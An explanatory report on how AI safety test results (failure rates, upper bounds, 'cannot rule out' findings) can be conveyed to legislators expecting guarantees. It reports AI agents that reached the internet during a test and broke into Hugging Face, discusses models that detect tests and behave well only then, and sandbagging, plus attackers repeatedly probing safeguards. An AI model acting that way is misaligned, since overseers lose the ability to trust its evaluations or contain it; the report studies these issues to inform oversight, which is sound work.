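# Communicating Probabilistic AI Safety Evidence to Legislators Who Expect Guarantees

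## What do legislators ask for, and what can safety testing tell them?

On 5 October 2026, members of the New York City Council asked staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta how large the risk of an AI catastrophe is, and none of them could put a number on it, as Stan reported in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (2026). The companies said they were committed to safety but could not guarantee that their systems would always stay within their safeguards, according to Twin Cities News Talk's *AI Leaders Struggle To Address Safety Risks* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary.

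Legislators who write rules for AI need to know how dangerous the systems are, and the simplest question is whether a given system is safe. Testers can rarely answer yes or no. They can report that a system did something forbidden in a certain share of trials, or that their tests did not rule out some dangerous ability, and either finding holds only under the conditions of the test. When legislators have to decide how to vote based on these findings, the conditions are easily lost or come across as evasion.

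Part of the difficulty is that developers train a model on enormous quantities of data instead of writing its behaviour line by line. In *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*, Gioino (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who testified in New York, as saying the field was "more like psychology than engineering". Nobody can yet predict a model's behaviour from its design, as an engineer can calculate from drawings what load a beam will bear, so testers have to run the model and observe what it does.

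Legislators also ask for different things. Julie Menin, the council's speaker, wanted a probability. Jumaane Williams, the city's elected watchdog, asked the companies which guardrail they would resist hardest, according to a press release from the NYC Public Advocate (2026). That is a policy question, which a company can answer without test results. A committee of the British House of Commons planned to ask the same four firms whether someone independent should test models before release. Of the three questions, only Menin's requires an estimate of risk, and it is the hardest to answer.

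### What an evaluation measures

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, or how it behaves, under stated conditions. In an explainer for policymakers, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) divides safety evaluations into two groups. The first measures only the model's output. For example, a tester might ask a fixed set of virology questions and count the correct answers. The second measures what people can do with the model. It includes red-teaming, in which testers try to get past the model's restrictions, and uplift studies, in which testers attempt a task with and without the model. The difference between their results with and without it is an estimate of how much the model helps.

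The distinction matters because a model that correctly recites a laboratory protocol may add little danger if people can find the same protocol with a web search.

To estimate the risk of bioweapons without letting anyone build one, testers measure something related, such as whether a model shortens the time a volunteer needs to plan a hypothetical attack, and infer the real danger from the result. CSET calls such measures proxies, and the inference can be wrong for several reasons. The model may have seen the test questions during training, which inflates its score. Results can also depend on who the volunteers are. In a RAND study of biological attack planning that CSET cites, the participants' own expertise had more to do with their success than access to a language model did. Finally, someone who can write a plan may be unable to carry it out.

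Good behaviour in a test is also a proxy for behaviour in other situations. Kokotajlo told the council about a group of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out computer tasks on their own) that reached the open internet during an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. He said the agents had "reasonable-looking scores on their alignment evaluations", which test whether a system behaves as its developers intend. The scores may have been accurate for the situations in those evaluations, but they did not predict what the agents did in a different one.

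### Who does the testing, and how results reach a legislature

Much of the evidence comes from developers, who have the earliest and fullest access to their own models. Governments have also set up testing bodies. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing for members of parliament, explains that the UK's AI Security Institute was the first state organisation of its kind and that it tests models before and after release. It was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025.

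Independent evaluators work by agreement with the developers. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given a team from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access to company hardware, office space and internal tools. *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)* (Neely, 2026) describes the terms. METR publishes its own risk assessments, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in categories it defines in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. From these terms, a legislator can tell who could have softened a conclusion before it was published.

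The results then reach legislators in several ways. A system card, which a developer publishes with a new model, describes the tests and their results, often at great length. A risk report makes a broader argument about how much danger a developer's models pose as of a certain date. Legislators also send letters with questions and get written replies. Their research staff write briefings, such as Rough's, which came out on 12 October 2026, the day before the Commons committee's planned hearing.

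Testimony is the most public way for test results to reach legislators, and probably the least precise. Chen's *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (2026) lists four company witnesses. Three held policy posts, and the fourth, Logan Graham, heads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which does testing. The hearing ran for just over ten hours with 106 speakers, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts*. A test result may pass through a technical report, a summary and a policy director's memory before a council member hears it in one sentence, and the test conditions are the easiest part to leave out.

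### Three kinds of finding

Three kinds of statement about AI risk reach legislatures, and the evidence behind them differs a great deal.

A measured failure rate is the share of uses or test runs in which a system does a specified harmful or forbidden thing. If testers send a chatbot 1,000 requests for instructions to make a nerve agent and it supplies them 12 times, its measured failure rate is 1.2%.

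A "cannot rule out" finding means that the evidence does not exclude a dangerous capability or behaviour. In a hypothetical uplift study, 20 volunteers attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory task with a model's help, and nine succeed. Another 20 attempt it without the model, and six succeed. The gap is 15 percentage points, but with so few people, chance could produce a gap of that size. By the usual calculation, the result is compatible with a model that lowers people's success rate by about 15 points and with one that raises it by about 45, so the testers cannot say whether the model helps. Anthropic gave this kind of finding as a reason for releasing Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards in May 2025.

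Experts estimate the chance of catastrophe by weighing arguments. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic the month before, told the New York City Council that humanity was "more likely than not" to lose control of AI on the current path (Izaguirre, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*, 2026). Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, puts the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three", according to Gioino.

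Ordinary statistics work for the nerve-agent test because the testers can define the event, repeat the trial many times and count how often it happens. They can then calculate how far the result might differ from the true rate by chance. But the calculation covers only requests like the ones in the test. If real users find cleverer wordings, the rate in use could be much higher than the calculated range.

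The uplift study also has statistics, but they only describe how volunteers did on a stand-in task. Whether a terrorist group would get similar help with a real pathogen depends on the group's skills, what it could learn elsewhere and all the steps after planning. No tester has a sample of those, so testers have to use judgement. A bigger study would narrow the 60-point range, but it wouldn't remove the need for that judgement.

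An AI takeover has never happened, and nobody can rerun the coming decades a thousand times to see how often one occurs. Coxon puts the probability above a half and Turner puts it at about a third, but there are no cases to count that could show which is closer. For the same reason, a margin of error like the one on an opinion poll would be meaningless here. Legislators can still learn from these figures how worried some well-placed people are, and they can ask for the reasons behind them.

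### Probability, confidence and residual risk

A probability is a number between 0% and 100% for how likely something is. People use it to express either how often something happens or how strongly they believe it will happen. The chatbot's 1.2% means about 12 failures in every 1,000 such requests over the long run. Turner's one in three for a takeover is a strength of belief, meaning that Turner considers it about as likely as rolling a one or a two with a fair die.

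In statistics, confidence describes the method behind an estimate. With 12 failures in 1,000 runs, a standard calculation gives a range of about 0.6% to 2.1% at 95% confidence. If many teams repeated the test and each calculated a range, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true failure rate. Testers could establish with 95% confidence that a system fails two times in five, so "95% confidence" does not mean "95% safe", though a listener can easily take it that way. Experts also use the word without a number, as in "low confidence", which means that they think their evidence is thin.

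Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, whereas chance variation remains even when a process is well understood. A gambler rolling a fair die cannot predict the next roll because of chance. A gambler who suspects that the die is loaded, but does not know how, also has epistemic uncertainty, and can reduce it by rolling the die many times or cutting it open. Much of the doubt about advanced AI is epistemic. In a briefing for members of parliament, Rough reports that researchers still disagree about what the risks are and how likely they are. Repeating the same test does little to resolve such doubt. For example, it reveals almost nothing about whether a model behaves differently outside the test.

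Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster says "30%" on a hundred occasions, the event follows on about thirty of them. Checking calibration takes many forecasts with known outcomes. A weather forecaster can collect these within months, but someone who forecasts human extinction cannot. A good record on nearer questions, such as when a model will first pass some test, is still at least weak evidence of sound judgement.

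Safeguards are measures that prevent or limit harm from a system, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its output, restricting who may use it, and monitoring what it does. According to Rough, the guardrails and filters on commercial systems are "not infallible". Residual risk is the risk that remains with safeguards in place, and it depends on more than how well they work. Suppose a filter stops 99% of attempts to extract dangerous instructions. If people make 1,000 attempts a year, about ten succeed. If they make a million, about 10,000 succeed. The harm also depends on what people can do with the instructions. A test of the filter measures neither the number of attempts nor the damage from each success, so "the filter works 99% of the time" only partly answers a legislator who asks how much danger is left.

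### Three meanings of "guarantee"

A legislator who asks a company to guarantee that its system is safe may want certainty about an outcome, such as that the model will never help anyone make a nerve agent. None of the findings described above can support that guarantee, because testers try only a sample of situations, and certainty would require covering all of them, including those nobody has thought of yet.

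A guarantee can also be a promise about what the company will do. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI gave the council one after declining to name a probability, saying that what mattered was "the commitment to safety". Dwyer also said, more definitely, that nobody should train a model without "an extremely strong case" that people can keep it under control. A company can honestly make such promises even when it is very unsure about outcomes, because it controls its own conduct. Their value to a legislator depends on whether anyone can check them. The New York State Senate's text of a bill on the most advanced models requires a developer's safety protocol to state its requirements in enough detail for the developer or an outsider to "readily ascertain" whether the developer has followed them. A general statement of commitment to safety would fail that standard, while a promise to run four specified tests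 before release and publish the results could pass it.

The third meaning is that the company accepts liability and pays if the system causes harm. A toaster maker that offers a warranty knows that a few toasters will fail and has agreed to bear the cost. According to Twin Cities News Talk, the companies in New York would not guarantee that they would accept legal responsibility for harm. Legislators may impose it on them anyway. A bipartisan group of US senators has pushed to make makers and users of advanced AI civilly and criminally liable for its misuse, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Strict liability, under which a company pays whether or not it was at fault, is also gaining support, though Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that it might not work and could curtail open-source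 AI, meaning models that anyone may download and alter.

An advantage of liability is that people can agree on who pays without first settling the true failure rate. It is weakest against the catastrophes Menin asked about, because a company can't compensate anyone for human extinction, and the damages from a much smaller disaster could still exceed everything it owns.

Companies also have a legal reason to avoid promising outcomes. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had deceived consumers about how safe ChatGPT is, especially for children. No court has yet ruled on the claims. As Neely points out, the suit is about what the company said about its product, so a witness who tells a legislature "yes, it is safe" may later have to defend that statement in court.

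## What does a clean test result prove?

The best result a safety test can produce is no failures. This result limits how high the failure rate can plausibly be, and readers can calculate the limit with school algebra. It doesn't show that the rate is zero, because a system that fails once in a million uses would pass almost any test of a few thousand trials.

Doctors faced this problem long before AI testers did. In the 1990s, some surgeons claimed to have had no deaths, or even no complications, in their keyhole operations. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded them that a complication not yet seen may still happen, and passed on a simple formula for how common it could be.

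### From zero failures to an upper bound

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and testers run n independent trials, meaning that the outcome of one trial doesn't change the chance of failure in another. The chance of seeing no failures is 1 − p in one trial, (1 − p)² in two, and (1 − p)ⁿ in all n.

If p were large, a long clean run would take a lot of luck. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%, so the upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run had only a 5% chance of happening:

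(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the nth root of both sides gives the exact bound, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive for small drug trials. Taking natural logarithms instead gives a shortcut. The left side becomes n × ln(1 − p) and the right side is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np ≈ 3 and

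p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which Eypasch and colleagues recommend for more than 30 cases. At 30 cases it gives an upper limit of 10%, compared with an exact limit of 9.5%, and the gap shrinks as the number of cases grows.

Suppose testers run an AI system through 3,000 independent trials and see no failures. The upper bound on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If people use the system a million times a day, a 0.1% failure rate would mean 1,000 failures a day. The clean test does not rule that out, though the true number could also be ten or none. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also multiplies failure rate by number of uses to compare models with similar benchmark scores.

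The formula also gives the number of trials needed to show that a failure rate is below a chosen limit. For a limit of one in a million, testers need about 3 million trials without a failure. Each tenfold reduction in the limit requires ten times as many trials.

The same reasoning applies when a test has some failures. With 3 failures in 3,000 trials, the upper bound is the failure rate that would give a 5% chance of seeing three or fewer failures, which is about 0.26%. At a million uses a day, that rate would mean about 2,600 failures daily. The measured rate is 0.1%, which is also the upper bound from the clean test, so a reader given only "0.1%" can't tell whether it is a best estimate or close to a worst case.

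Many test results are published without any such bound. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. It found that 79% relied mainly or only on pass/fail rates, and that benchmarks typically gave a single figure with no range around it.

### What the 95% refers to

The bound means that if the true failure rate were 0.1% or higher, at most 5% of such tests would come out clean. As with the range around the chatbot's 1.2%, the 95% confidence level describes the method, and it holds only if all the method's assumptions do. Reading it as a 95% chance that the true rate is below 0.1% is a common fallacy, according to *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to misreadings of statistics.

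An extreme case shows why the reversal fails. Imagine 1,000 systems that all have a true failure rate of 0.2%. Two or three would get through 3,000 trials without a failure by luck. The statement "the rate is below 0.1%" would be false for every one of those, even though the testers had done everything right.

To state a probability about the rate itself, someone has to say what they believed before the test. Bayesian statistics combines this earlier belief, called a prior, with the test results. If the prior treats every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible, the upper bound is 3/(n + 1), nearly the same as 3/n. A Bayesian with that prior can say there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.1%. But the prior also implies an even chance that the system fails more than half the time, which few people would believe about a chatbot trained to refuse dangerous requests.

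A more realistic prior can greatly change the answer. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, describe a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients before a scan. The old agent caused serious reactions in 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given the new agent had one, so the rule of three gives a bound of 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's known rate. Someone who expected the new agent to be about as safe as the old one, and thought it 95% likely to be less than five times as risky, would end up 95% sure that the rate is below 0.11%.

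Most of the difference comes from the prior, so the question becomes whether the prior is reasonable. For a new AI model, the natural comparison is with the developer's previous model, but people often disagree about whether the two are similar in the ways that matter.

Winkler and colleagues also object to treating an upper bound as the cautious choice in every calculation. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme that had correctly cleared about 13,000 others. The chance that she had the disease was about 2% if the false-alarm rate was set at the rule of three's upper bound, but about 5% with Winkler and colleagues' best estimate of that rate, so assuming the worst about false alarms made the disease look less likely. The same could happen with software that monitors AI systems for dangerous behaviour, where a pessimistic false-alarm rate would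 make a real alarm seem less worth investigating.

### How far a clean result should change someone's mind

A clean test is evidence of safety only to the extent that an unsafe system would probably have failed it. For 3,000 independent trials, the chances are as follows.

| True failure rate | Failures a day at a million uses | Chance of a clean test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | practically none |
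| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 74% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 97% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 99.7% |

The test is very good at catching a system that fails once in 100 uses. It hardly distinguishes the systems in the last two rows, although one fails ten times as often as the other.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures how far one result can move belief. The method compares two hypotheses, usually a harm rate and half that rate, and calculates how much more likely a clean result is under the lower rate. Suppose a legislator thinks a system is equally likely to fail once in 1,000 uses or once in 2,000. After 3,000 clean trials, the probability of the higher rate should fall from 50% to about 18%. If the two rates are instead one in 100,000 and one in 200,000, the same result lowers it only to 49.6%.

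For any size of test, there is a harm rate below which a clean result shifts belief very little. Kaur puts the limit of a feasible benchmark at 100,000 independent trials and asks for a result that at least halves the odds of the worse hypothesis. This puts the boundary at about 1.4 harms per 100,000 uses, or 14 a day at a million uses a day. Kaur doesn't claim that help with biological or nuclear weapons falls below the boundary, because nobody has good figures for how often models give it.

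Kaur defends benchmarks against critics who consider them close to worthless, as long as the harm rate is high enough for the test set to detect. A system with a 1% harm rate has less than a 5% chance of passing 299 trials without a failure. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, is therefore large enough to detect a 1% rate. But a model with a harm rate of one in 1,000 would pass AdvBench without a failure 59% of the time. The largest of the eight test sets in Kaur's audit has 2,100 items, and a clean run on it shows with 95% confidence that the harm rate is below about 0.14%.

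How much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who starts from even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times worse than delaying a safe one. This regulator needs 9,204 clean trials to conclude that the harm rate is one in 2,000 rather than one in 1,000, and 92,097 to conclude that it is one in 20,000 rather than one in 10,000.

These calculations assume that the trials are independent, that the testers notice every failure, and that the test resembles real use. In practice, each of these assumptions can be wrong.

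### Repeated prompts and missed failures

A prompt is the text a user gives a model. Testers can reach 3,000 trials by writing 3,000 prompts, but writing 100 and running each 30 times takes less work. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get different answers.

If the model handles a given prompt the same way every time, the 29 repeats of each prompt add no information. The 3,000 runs then count as only 100 trials, and the upper bound is 3%, or 30,000 failures a day at a million daily uses. If the repeats are only loosely related, the runs count as more than 100 trials. A standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per prompt and ρ measures how alike their outcomes are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With ρ at 0.1, the 3,000 runs count as about 770 trials and the bound is about 0.4%. Kaur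 warns that the correction is approximate, and that the same problem arises when testers produce many prompts by rewording a few templates.

Repeating a prompt is still useful because it can reveal failures that a single run could easily miss. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), the estimated failure rate was near zero after a few runs of each prompt and rose with more runs. Failures occurred about 5.5% of the time even at temperature zero, the setting that makes a model's choice of words least random. Repeats show how reliably the model handles a given prompt, but testing how it copes with a wider range of requests requires new prompts.

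A published result may not make clear which kind of trial the developer counted. Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model said that 4 of 328 test prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur points out that the company sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not say how many of those were harmful. A legislator would want the rate per response, because responses are what users receive. *Andrew Gelman on Uncertainty in AI Evaluations* (2025) reproduces a comment in which Ted Sanders, who works at OpenAI, similarly notes that even the "sample size" is ambiguous when a test has several topics, 150 questions and ten answers to each question.

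The count of failures can be wrong too. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises anyone reading a report of zero adverse events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. In AI testing, another model often grades the answers. If the grader misses half the failures, 3,000 clean trials give an upper bound on the failure rate of 0.2% instead of 0.1%.

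A test result also depends on what counts as a failure. The stress-testing study that multiplies failure rates by use compares three definitions: harmful answers only, harmful answers plus any other failure to refuse, and both of these plus gibberish. One model in the study, GPT-OSS, produced gibberish 6.1% of the time, so it looks much worse under the broadest definition than under the narrowest.

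### When use differs from the test

Suppose all 3,000 clean trials were in English, but 1% of the system's million daily uses are in a language that its safety training barely covered. If the system fails in a fifth of those uses, it produces 2,000 failures a day, twice as many as a 0.1% failure rate would produce. The 0.1% figure was calculated correctly, but it applies only to use in English.

More generally, Kaur argues that a clean result puts no upper bound on the failure rate in use unless there is some reason to think that the test resembles real use. To check the resemblance, Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures of similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. That is partly by design, since most people don't ask chatbots for help with crimes. The comparison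 doesn't show how well the benchmarks match real attackers' requests, because Kaur knew of no large public collection of those.

How often people encounter a failure also depends on what they ask for. Yu and colleagues estimate this for Claude 3 Haiku by multiplying the share of test requests it failed to refuse by how common each kind of request is in real conversations. The model refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content, but requests for sexual content were over 100 times as common in real use. This gives about 11 unrefused self-harm requests per million queries and about 9,000 unrefused requests for sexual content.

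Software engineers faced the same difficulty decades ago. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note that an operating system's reliability varies greatly between sites because people use it differently. They knew of no way to calculate a program's reliability in one setting from tests in another.

### Attackers who try many times

So far p has been the chance that a single use goes wrong. Someone who wants the system to fail can simply try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

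1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The highest success rate that the clean test of 3,000 trials doesn't rule out is p = 0.1%. At that rate, an attacker has about a 1% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts, 9.5% in 100, 63% in 1,000, and 95% in 3,000. The rule of three rests on the same calculation, because a tester facing this rate would have only a 5% chance of seeing no successes in 3,000 trials.

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of succeeding. A real attacker learns from each refusal and may do much better than the formula predicts. But a company that watches for repeated attempts can close the account after the first few, which keeps k small. Testing the model alone doesn't measure either effect.

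Testers can imitate a determined attacker by running a campaign, in which an expert keeps changing tactics until they break the model or run out of time. Kaur stresses that a campaign is one trial, however many prompts it contains, because each prompt depends on the answers before it. But one campaign can provide a lot of evidence. Suppose a campaign would break 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of acceptably safe ones. If it fails to break a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold. Kaur calculates that an ordinary benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence about a harm rate of one in 1,000.

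If the campaign would also break 85% of the acceptably safe models, its failure cuts the odds by only a third. So a high success rate against other models isn't enough to make a campaign informative. Kaur made up these percentages to illustrate the method. To find real ones, testers would have to run the same campaign against a model they know to be dangerous, and Kaur says almost no laboratory publishes the results of such a test.

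### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a bridge under inspection, some AI models can tell that they are probably being tested, and may act differently because of it. If they do, the failure rate in testing is a poor guide to the failure rate in use, even if the test prompts are perfect copies of real ones.

A larger test doesn't solve this. Before a test of 3,000 trials, a legislator might believe there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous but behaves well whenever it detects a test, a 45% chance that it fails openly once in 1,000 uses, and a 45% chance that it practically never fails. A clean result cuts the probability of open failures from 45% to about 4%. A dangerous model that detects the test would certainly produce a clean result, so the probability of that case rises from 10% to about 17%. After 3 million clean trials, it would be about 18%.

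The legislator in this example still has good reason to feel better, because the total probability of a dangerous model has fallen from 55% to 21%. But nearly all the remaining danger is of a kind that more trials of the same sort can't reveal. Navaie (2026) warns in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that an apparent pass may itself be evidence that a model is hiding its behaviour. In the example, that is true only in the weak sense that a pass raises the probability of hiding, by an amount that depends almost entirely on how likely the legislator thought hiding was at the start.

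### A statistical certificate

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes basing regulation on upper bounds, through a two-stage certificate. First, a public authority sets the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions in which it applies. Then the developer runs a statistical test, which doesn't require examining the model's internals, and passes if the upper bound on the failure rate is no higher than the limit. The appeal for a legislature is that it decides how much risk to accept, while engineers only check whether a system meets the limit.

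The test starts from a real input, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and makes many slightly altered copies, for example with glare or a scratched lens. For each copy, it records the score the system gave to the highest-scoring wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, the developer can estimate how often one would be high enough to cause an error, even if no error occurred in the sample. Averaging these estimates over many inputs gives an overall failure rate.

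A mathematical result called Hoeffding's inequality then gives the margin of error. The margin is wide because the inequality holds for any quantity that stays between 0 and 1, however the values are distributed. For 3,000 trials with no failures, its standard form puts the upper bound on the failure rate at about 2.2%, compared with 0.1% from the rule of three. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would take about 1.5 million trials. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is "notoriously conservative" and could lead developers to abandon systems that are safe enough.

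At the very low failure rates Levy and Perl have in mind, the number of samples required is impossibly large. Their example is an automatic braking system for cars, with a limit of one failure in a billion, which they borrow from aviation. They note that a developer can use the inequality to calculate in advance how many samples a test needs. Establishing this rate with 99% confidence would take about 2.3 quintillion samples, or over 70 years of testing at a billion samples a second. The braking example is a demonstration on paper, and they say that a full validation would require certifying a real system.

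The assumption that scores follow a bell curve is another weakness, especially for language models. When the alterations were random typing errors in a sentence, the scores often did not follow one, and the formal guarantee does not hold in those cases. Levy and Perl report that the estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the true figure. That is close enough when the figure is about 94%, as it was there, but not to show that a failure rate is below 0.1%, because the error is larger than the rate.

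Levy and Perl acknowledge that the certificate covers only accidental failures under the agreed conditions, so it doesn't measure the risk from attackers. There is always some chance that the true failure rate is higher than the certified one, and they think the law must explicitly allow for this.

### Failure rates too low to test

In civil aviation, the usual limit for catastrophic failures is one in a billion per hour of flight. In the early 1990s, engineers argued about whether anyone could show that software met this limit. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long a test would take. If a system had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, testers running one copy would wait on average over 1.1 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they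 would wait 114 years.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian reasoning. If observers know nothing about a program except that it has run for 1,000 hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will fail within the next 1,000. To expect a billion hours without failure, they would first have to observe a billion such hours. They could get by with less testing if they started with a strong belief in the program's reliability, but that belief would need its own evidence. If someone tests a program for 1,000 hours and concludes that it will probably run for a million without failing, that conclusion comes almost entirely from their initial belief.

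One way around the problem is to combine several safeguards. If three teams write the same program separately, and each version fails once in a million runs, at least two should fail on the same run only about three times in a trillion. That holds only if the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson gave 27 versions of a program a million inputs each. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict.

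AI companies also combine safeguards, such as refusal training and an output filter. If each misses one attack in 1,000, both will miss the same attack one time in a million only if their failures are independent. They may not be, since an attack written in an unusual code might get past both for the same reason. Showing that such shared failures almost never happen would take about as many trials as testing the combined system directly.

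Littlewood and Strigini thought that other kinds of evidence, such as a developer's track record or formal proof, could each add some confidence, but not enough to establish such low failure rates. They suggested designing the wider system to rely less on the software. British nuclear guidelines of the time assumed that safety-critical software would fail at least once in every 10,000 times it was needed, however good it seemed, and plants had separate safety mechanisms for those failures.

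Computers are much faster than they were in 1993, and simulated tests can be far longer. In their retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote that their basic message still held. They also corrected readers who thought they had set a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it. They added that in very long simulated tests, the number of trials matters less than whether the test equipment works and whether the program that judges the results can recognise a failure. A developer with enough computing power might now manage the 3 million clean trials needed to show a failure rate below one in a million, but more trials would not correct a faulty grader or a poor choice of prompts.

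## What does "cannot rule out" mean in an AI safety report?

If a system completes 3,000 trials without a failure, testers can estimate an upper limit on how often it fails when people use it as they did. But safety reports often address whether a model could do something dangerous if someone tried hard enough to make it, and more trials help little with that question. If testers can't get a model to write a working cyberattack with one method, trying that method 3,000 times only confirms that it doesn't work. Someone else may have a better method, so the testers write that they "cannot rule out" the ability.

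### Why ability is easier to show than inability

When a model completes a task, it shows that it can do at least that much, which Barnett and Thiergart (2024) call a lower bound on its ability. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, they argue that tests cannot establish an upper bound, a level of ability that the model does not exceed.

The difficulty lies in elicitation, which means getting a model to perform at its best by rewording the request, giving it software tools or training it further. Nobody has a reliable way to tell when elicitation is complete. In one benchmark that Barnett and Thiergart describe, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the software memory flaws of one common type. Other researchers then built better tools around the same model. With those tools, it exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and all of them when allowed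 several, so the original 5% reflected the testers' tools as much as the model's ability.

OpenAI acknowledged in its system card for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that browses the web and carries out tasks on its own, that evaluations "represent a lower bound for potential capabilities". The same document reports that when SecureBio, an outside group, tested the agent on laboratory biology, the agent began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of working through a long series of steps. It scored below o3, an older model, so someone who saw only those scores could have concluded that the new agent was less capable.

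A model's failure in a capability test is still some evidence that it lacks the capability. As with a clean safety test, the strength of that evidence depends on how likely a capable model would have been to pass. Failure in an afternoon's testing with crude tools is weak evidence, while failure after months of testing by specialists with every advantage would be much stronger. Barnett and Thiergart's argument is strongest against developers who treat the weak evidence as if it were the strong kind.

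### When testers can exclude a danger

Barnett and Thiergart allow an exception for misuse, meaning harm that people do with a model's help. To rule it out, testers only need to find what an attacker could get out of the model, not everything the model could ever do. They can also give themselves an advantage over the attacker, for example by testing a version of the model without safety training or by training it specifically for the dangerous task. If skilled biologists can't get useful help from that version, an amateur using the public product probably can't either.

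Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, set out three assumptions behind such a conclusion:

- The testers have thought of every route to harm that an attacker would find.
- The test task is one that a model must be able to do before it can do the dangerous one.
- The testers have drawn out at least as much ability as an attacker could.

The head start disappears if someone steals the model or the developer lets anyone download it, because attackers can then retrain it too. It also shrinks against a government with its own experts. Barnett and Thiergart thought it extremely likely that the evaluations of 2024 missed important routes to harm or drew out too little of the models' ability, so they thought ruling out a capability this way was possible in principle but had not yet been achieved.

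Developers can add a safety margin by testing for something easier than the real danger. Anthropic used hacking puzzles, reasoning that a model without the skills to solve them was unlikely to help experts with real attacks. The company also once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded in any of ten attempts, because a model that succeeds 10% of the time can probably be improved. Such a model would pass about 65% of the time, compared with 10% if it had one attempt. Both examples come from *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025).

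As models improve, the margin between what they can do and what would be dangerous shrinks. If a model fails a task that is easier than the dangerous one, testers have evidence that it is safe. Once a model passes the easier task, they lose that evidence, but the pass doesn't prove that the model can do the dangerous task. Until they have a harder test, they can only say that they don't know whether it can.

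Barnett and Thiergart see no comparable way to rule out danger from a model that might act against its developers' wishes. The model might use abilities that testers had not found, or deliberately fail a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Extra training can counter sandbagging where people have examples of the skill to train on, but they have none for a method of attack that no human has discovered.

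### How a framework turns doubt into safeguards

A safety framework has to specify what happens when testers don't know whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Under one possible rule, the developer adds safeguards only once tests show that the model has crossed it. Under a stricter rule, the developer adds them unless tests show that it hasn't. The rules differ in who bears the burden of proof, so when tests are inconclusive, only the stricter rule requires the added safeguards.

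The stricter rule makes sense when a missed danger does far more harm than a false alarm. Suppose that unnecessary safeguards do 1 unit of harm, and that releasing a dangerous model without safeguards does 100. If the safeguards work, they are worth having whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds about 1%. A developer following this rule would rightly add safeguards to many models that turn out not to need them, so a legislator can't conclude from the safeguards alone that the developer thinks the danger is likely.

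Real frameworks leave room for judgement. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) describes how OpenAI's staff compile test results into a report for an internal advisory group, which weighs all the evidence, including how sound the tests were. The ratings therefore depend on people's judgement as well as the test results. A "High" rating requires safeguards to be in place before release, and a "Critical" rating requires them during development as well.

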